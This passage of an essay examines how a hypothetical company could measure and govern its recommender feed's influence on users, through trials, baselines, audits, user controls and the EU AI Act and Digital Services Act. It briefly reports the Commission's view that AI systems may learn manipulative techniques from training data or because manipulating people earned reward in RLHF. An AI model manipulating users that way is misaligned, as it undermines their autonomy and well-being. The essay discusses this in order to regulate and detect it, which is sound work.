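A plausible explanation can mislead badly, as one drug trial showed. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave survivors drugs that suppressed them. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. Similarly, if the invented company's engineers decided that their feed worked by reminding people of their friends, they would still need to check how its users were sleeping.

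### How a feed differs from a drug

Lithium tablets contain the same substance that was tested in the trials, but a company keeps retraining its feed. Users and writers also adapt to the feed, so a measurement from March may be wrong by June. Companies seldom tell users about these changes, whereas a doctor who switched a patient's drug without telling them would face serious consequences.

Medical trials also have an agreed endpoint, the outcome that decides whether a treatment worked. Patients and doctors agree, for example, that a relapse is bad. The invented company chose return visits as its endpoint because they are good for the company, and its users may not agree on a better one. Almost everyone would object to losing sleep, but some would like a feed to make them more interested in politics and others would hate it. London's argument supports trusting a system that reliably does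 what we want, so it can't settle what we should want a feed to do.

An even more awkward difference is that a feed may alter the preferences people use to judge it. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* points out that recommender systems learn people's preferences, adapt to them and in doing so change them, which makes it hard to tell whether a system is discovering what someone likes or teaching them to like it. Medicine has some of this problem too. Some patients on lithium miss the energy of their manic periods and see the drug differently when they are ill. But a psychiatrist knows about this and can discuss it with a patient who is well, whereas nobody has told Ana which of her tastes the feed might change.

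The same article proposes that companies which experiment on users should meet the standards of medical research, including informed consent and review by an ethics board. This would rule out an experiment like Facebook's with emotional posts, at least in the form it took. However, if the rule covered only experiments, a company would need consent to show a new ordering of posts to half its users and measure the effect, but not to show it to everyone without measuring anything. It would be better to require consent or review for the influence itself, whether or not the company is studying it.

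Consent also requires an acceptable way to refuse. A patient can refuse lithium and still see the same doctor. If the company offers only one ordering, Ana can refuse it only by leaving the app and losing touch with the people she follows there.

### Telling people the average effects

A medicine's leaflet lists possible side effects and roughly how many people get them. The company could write a similar leaflet for its feed: "In a test with two million users, this ordering led one more person in every 100 to open the app the next day. Users also slept ten minutes less a night on average." It would need a randomised experiment for every outcome it listed, and it would have to say which ordering it compared against, who took part and how long the test lasted.

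Ana still couldn't tell from this how much sleep she was losing. An average of ten minutes might mean ten minutes for everybody, or an hour for one user in six and nothing for the rest. The company could also publish the share of users in each group who slept less than six hours. If this rose from 12% to 20%, readers would know that some people were losing sleep they could hardly spare, though not who they were. The company could also report results separately for teenagers or for people with insomnia, who might then have good reason to choose another ordering.

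Disclosure lets people decide whether to accept an influence, but it may do little for those who keep using the system. Warnings did not protect people from biased writing assistants, for example. *Manipulation and the AI Act* cites evidence that labelling something as AI can deepen people's trust in it. It also argues that transparency duties won't prevent the harm a chatbot may do over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. A leaflet based on a one-day test would omit such harm too.

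### Comparing people with a baseline

A company could instead compare how its users' preferences develop with how they would have developed without the system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a method for this. Developers first choose preference shifts that they regard as safe. They then use a model of how people's preferences change to estimate the shifts a new recommender would cause. If these differ a lot from the safe ones, developers should investigate the recommender further, or train it with a penalty for such differences.

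One candidate for safe shifts is what the paper calls "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur if a recommender picked everything at random. Random picks are meant to approximate having no recommender. In the paper's main example, preferences under random recommendations stay fairly diffuse and drift in the opposite direction from where trained recommenders push them. The penalty also led to safer recommenders in the paper's tests. But those tests could compare the estimates with the true rules by which preferences changed, and nobody knows those rules for real people.

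The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that 30% of users want more political posts at the start of a three-month experiment, and that the company randomly gives each user one of four feeds. These figures are invented:

| Feed | Want more political posts afterwards | Effect of the new ordering by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New ordering | 36% | |
| Old ordering | 38% | −2 points |
| Chronological | 33% | +3 points |
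| Random posts | 25% | +11 points |

The company could truthfully announce that its new ordering makes people less keen on politics, while a critic could truthfully accuse it of making them much keener.

It isn't obvious which baseline is neutral. Random posts might bore people so much that they lose interest in politics. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Without the app, its users might watch television news instead, which would also influence them.

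I think it helps to choose the baseline according to the decision somebody has to make.

A company choosing between two orderings should compare them with each other, while a user wondering whether to delete the app needs to know what people do without it. The baseline is only a point of comparison, because preferences can get worse without a recommender, and a good music recommender may change them by introducing someone to jazz. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts* concedes that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. Such mistakes seem tolerable if the penalty is an investigation, but less so if it is a ban.

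Matching the baseline also doesn't show that a feed has had no effect on its users. If the new ordering led 100,000 users to start wanting more political posts and another 100,000 to stop wanting more, the overall share who wanted more would stay the same.

### Asking people before and afterwards

The company could also ask users the two questions that Carroll and colleagues suggest. Before showing people the new ordering, it would ask how much time they want to spend on the app, and afterwards it would ask whether they approve of how they have changed. It has to record the first answer when people give it, since they tend to misremember their old opinions as matching their new ones.

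Suppose users say in advance that they would like to spend 30 minutes a day on the app. The company then randomly assigns them the old or the new ordering, and they spend an average of 41 minutes a day with the old one and 44 with the new one. The new ordering has moved people three minutes further from what they said they wanted. The method can measure this influence across a population, at least on average, without anyone having to notice or explain it.

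People can be wrong about what they will enjoy, which is a reason to ask them again afterwards. But suppose Ana wanted to spend 30 minutes on the feed, spent 44 and now says she is delighted. She may have found something worthwhile, or the feed may have lowered her standards, as when a smoker stops wanting to quit. Her answers before and after would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

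The company could learn more by giving her the old ordering for a month and then asking what she thought of the new one. Some drug trials include a similar break, to let one treatment wear off before the next begins. The break wouldn't undo lasting changes. For instance, the accounts people found through X's feed would still be there.

Asking people whether they approve of how a feed changed them also assumes they know that it did. It would be better to ask both groups something they can answer, such as whether they are happy with how they spend their evenings, and compare their answers. The company would have to include people who had left the app, because otherwise an ordering's approval rating could rise simply because everyone who disliked it had left.

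### Independent audits

A company that measures its own feed can choose which outcomes to measure, stop when the results look good, and leave the other results unpublished. An independent auditor could choose the outcomes and publish them in advance, assign the feed orderings at random, and report every result. The experiment on X's feed is a good model, partly because the researchers didn't need X's help, but its sample was only large enough to detect shifts in opinion of several percentage points.

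Smaller effects take far more people to detect. A rise from 60% to 61% takes about 75,000 users, and a rise of a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If 1% of people would develop some sleep disorder anyway, and the new ordering causes it in one more person in every 10,000, an experiment would need about 31 million users for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Only the largest platforms have that many, so auditors need their cooperation or a law that compels it. Drug trials are also usually too small to find rare side effects, which is why regulators keep collecting reports after a drug is on sale.

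Auditors of a feed also have to repeat their audits, because the company may retrain the feed soon after each one. One solution would be to keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an older or simpler ordering permanently, as Twitter did. Auditors could then compare this group with everyone else at any time. The comparison would still miss effects that spread between users, and people in the group might reasonably ask why they were put in it.

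### Letting users steer

On 13 October 2026, Meta introduced new controls for Facebook, which *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes. Users can see which topics the system has inferred they are interested in, add or remove topics, and tell a chatbot in plain language what they want. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The controls apply to the main feed and to short videos, and Meta says that recommendations respond immediately. These controls require no knowledge of how the feed influences anyone. They also let users act on their own view of what is good for them, so nobody has to agree on an endpoint.

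*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that Meta combines users' requests about what they see with its existing signals, although users might expect a request to be final. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks what happens when a request conflicts with what the person does next. For example, somebody who asked for fewer disaster videos may still watch the next one to the end. Trattner wants an explicit pause or removal to last as long as the platform said it would, and suggests testing whether excluded topics return early.

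These controls work by topic, but the invented feed's influence doesn't seem to depend on any topic. If Ana asked for less politics, the new ordering might bring her back just as reliably with posts about gardening. She could type "stop doing whatever it is that makes me come back", but the engineers don't know which posts or positions to change, and a chatbot would have no more information than they do.

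She would be better off with a button that restored the old ordering. It would work whatever the mechanism was, and if enough people used it, the company might have to reconsider. But as Trattner says, controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. Many of the people who most need the button may never look for it, because they haven't noticed anything wrong.

### Refusing to use what nobody can explain

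Under the strictest policy, a company would not release an influence until it could explain how that influence worked. This would protect users from the new ordering even if nobody had measured its effects on sleep, and would give the company a strong incentive to fund research into how its models work.

The policy would also exclude much that people value, such as an ordering that helped lonely people make friends, if nobody knew how it did so. It is also unclear what the company could use instead. Anyone can explain how a chronological feed picks its posts, so it has no model gap. But it still has a response gap, because that explanation doesn't cover why reading posts in that order makes people feel or act as they do. If the policy requires explaining both the selection and the response, few feeds or newspapers would pass.

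Companies under such a policy would also be tempted to accept the first plausible explanation, such as "it reminds people of their friends", even if it accounted for only a tenth of the effect.

A more moderate policy would require more evidence when more is at stake. A company could use an unexplained ordering if it had measured the effects people could reasonably worry about, the change was easy to reverse, and users gained something from it. It would need much better evidence for an ordering that affected children or elections. The invented company can reverse its new ordering, but it hasn't measured very much or shown that users benefit.

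### The ban on manipulation in the AI Act

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to a final text that also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, groups as well as individuals, and systems that change behaviour unintentionally. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

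In its final form, the article prohibits an AI system that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if other conditions also hold. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behavior of individuals or groups by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody.

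One change in the wording might matter for population-level influence. The Parliament's version of June 2023, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes, mentioned groups but still required that "the person" make a decision "that that person would not have otherwise taken". The final text uses "them" and "they" instead, so an authority could perhaps rely on an experiment showing that a group had decided differently, without identifying the individuals whose decisions changed. This may be reading too much into a pronoun, but the Commission's guidelines also refer to decisions that "the person or the group of persons" would not have made.

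artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 29* gives part of the reasoning behind the article. It describes techniques that persuade people to engage in unwanted behaviours, or that nudge them into decisions in a way that "subverts and impairs their autonomy". The recital also covers people who know that something is trying to influence them but can't resist it, so a company can't escape the ban just by announcing what its system does.

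The European Commission published its guidelines in February 2025. They are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). According to the full text, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a system can use "purposefully manipulative" techniques without any human intending it to. It may have learned them from training data that contain many examples of manipulation, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or because manipulating people was a way to score well in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

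Manipulative behaviour is exempt if it is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines don't define "incidental". The new ordering's influence on return visits is clearly not incidental, because the company trained it to have that effect, but the lost sleep might be incidental.

### Would the ban cover the invented feed?

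An authority would first have to show that the feed uses one of the three kinds of technique. The guidelines' description of subliminal techniques closely follows the broad definition by Bermúdez and colleagues. Taken literally, that description covers the new ordering, since users don't know how it works. But the European Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines in the Act. Most of its examples involve things people don't perceive, such as hidden images and very quiet sounds. Another example, a system that alters people's sense of time and makes them impatient and dependent, is closer to a feed.

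It would be hard to call the ordering manipulative or deceptive without knowing how it works, for example whether it makes people uneasy or starts conversations between friends. The experiment proves that the ordering changes behaviour, but can't prove that the ordering does so by a means the Act prohibits.

The size of the effect is another obstacle, because the distortion must be substantial. Under the guidelines, the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case". An ordering that raised everyone's chance of returning by one percentage point would surely fall short. One that gave 10,000 people a compulsion might qualify, but the company's experiment can't distinguish between the two. Authorities would normally consider an "average" member of the affected group, who would be unharmed in the second case. They may examine specific individuals when a system personalises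 its influence, but they would first have to find them.

The harm would also have to be significant. The European Commission mentions insomnia as a possible result of addictive design, and notes that psychological harm can build up over time. An average loss of ten minutes' sleep a night seems too small to qualify, unless some people are losing hours.

The guidelines are more helpful on what people need to know. Under them, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour. These requirements mostly concern effects and don't mention the mechanism, though the guidelines allow for "other contextual information" that matters to the decision. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had similarly proposed that an informed decision should include understanding the AI's influence. It also proposed that the Act cover changes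 in preferences, since a system could change what people want long before they act on it. The final article refers only to behaviour.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms whether or not they manipulate anyone. According to Trattner's summary, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

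The hypothetical company could comply with Article 27 by saying that it ranks posts by how likely they are to bring each user back. This is true and usefully discloses the objective, but it doesn't describe the mechanism or the effects. Article 38 may help more than it seems to, because a feed without profiling gives users an alternative and gives outside researchers a second feed to randomly assign people to.

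Articles 34 and 35 are about effects. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks that arise from their services, including their recommender systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include harm to elections, public debate, and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must do this at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request data. But an audit of whether a platform has complied with these duties doesn't necessarily measure what its feed does to people. None of these rules would apply to the invented company, because two million users is too few.

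In February 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. It said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features might harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok can still respond to these preliminary findings. The Commission relied on outcomes that TikTok could have measured, and did not need to explain how TikTok's model chose its videos. The invented company could check one of those outcomes, late-night use, in a few minutes.

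Neither law gives users a general right to reset their feeds. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets, but the guidelines are voluntary. Trattner would like stronger rights to correct recommendations, and mentions the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission was still preparing in November 2026, as an opportunity to specify further protections.

### Does ignorance excuse a provider?

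A company can't defend itself under the AI Act merely by saying that it didn't know how its system influenced people. The Act prohibits certain effects as well as certain objectives, and the European Commission says that neither the company nor the system has to intend harm for the ban to apply. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot meant to promote healthy living encourages some users to exercise dangerously hard. Even if the developers never wanted this, the system would fall under the ban if it could distort people's behaviour in a seriously harmful way and they had not taken appropriate precautions.

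The test is whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, much as it is for culpable ignorance. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the company could neither control nor foresee, such as depression caused by something in a user's private life.

Not understanding its own system may still help the company in practice. The guidelines say that the opacity of a system "may affect the conclusion" about whether it caused the harm, but not in which direction. An authority might find that it can't prove anything about a system nobody understands, or it might refuse to let a company benefit from opacity it created. A randomised experiment would settle whether the new ordering changed people's behaviour or made them lose sleep, but not whether it used a manipulative technique. If the company couldn't explain the ordering, a violation would be hardest to prove on that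 second question.

The Digital Services Act leaves less room for the defence that no one can identify a technique, because a very large platform must assess its recommender's risks either way. A platform that tested a new feed ordering, found that users lost sleep and restored the old ordering would be in a much better position than one that could explain its feed perfectly but had never checked its effect on sleep.
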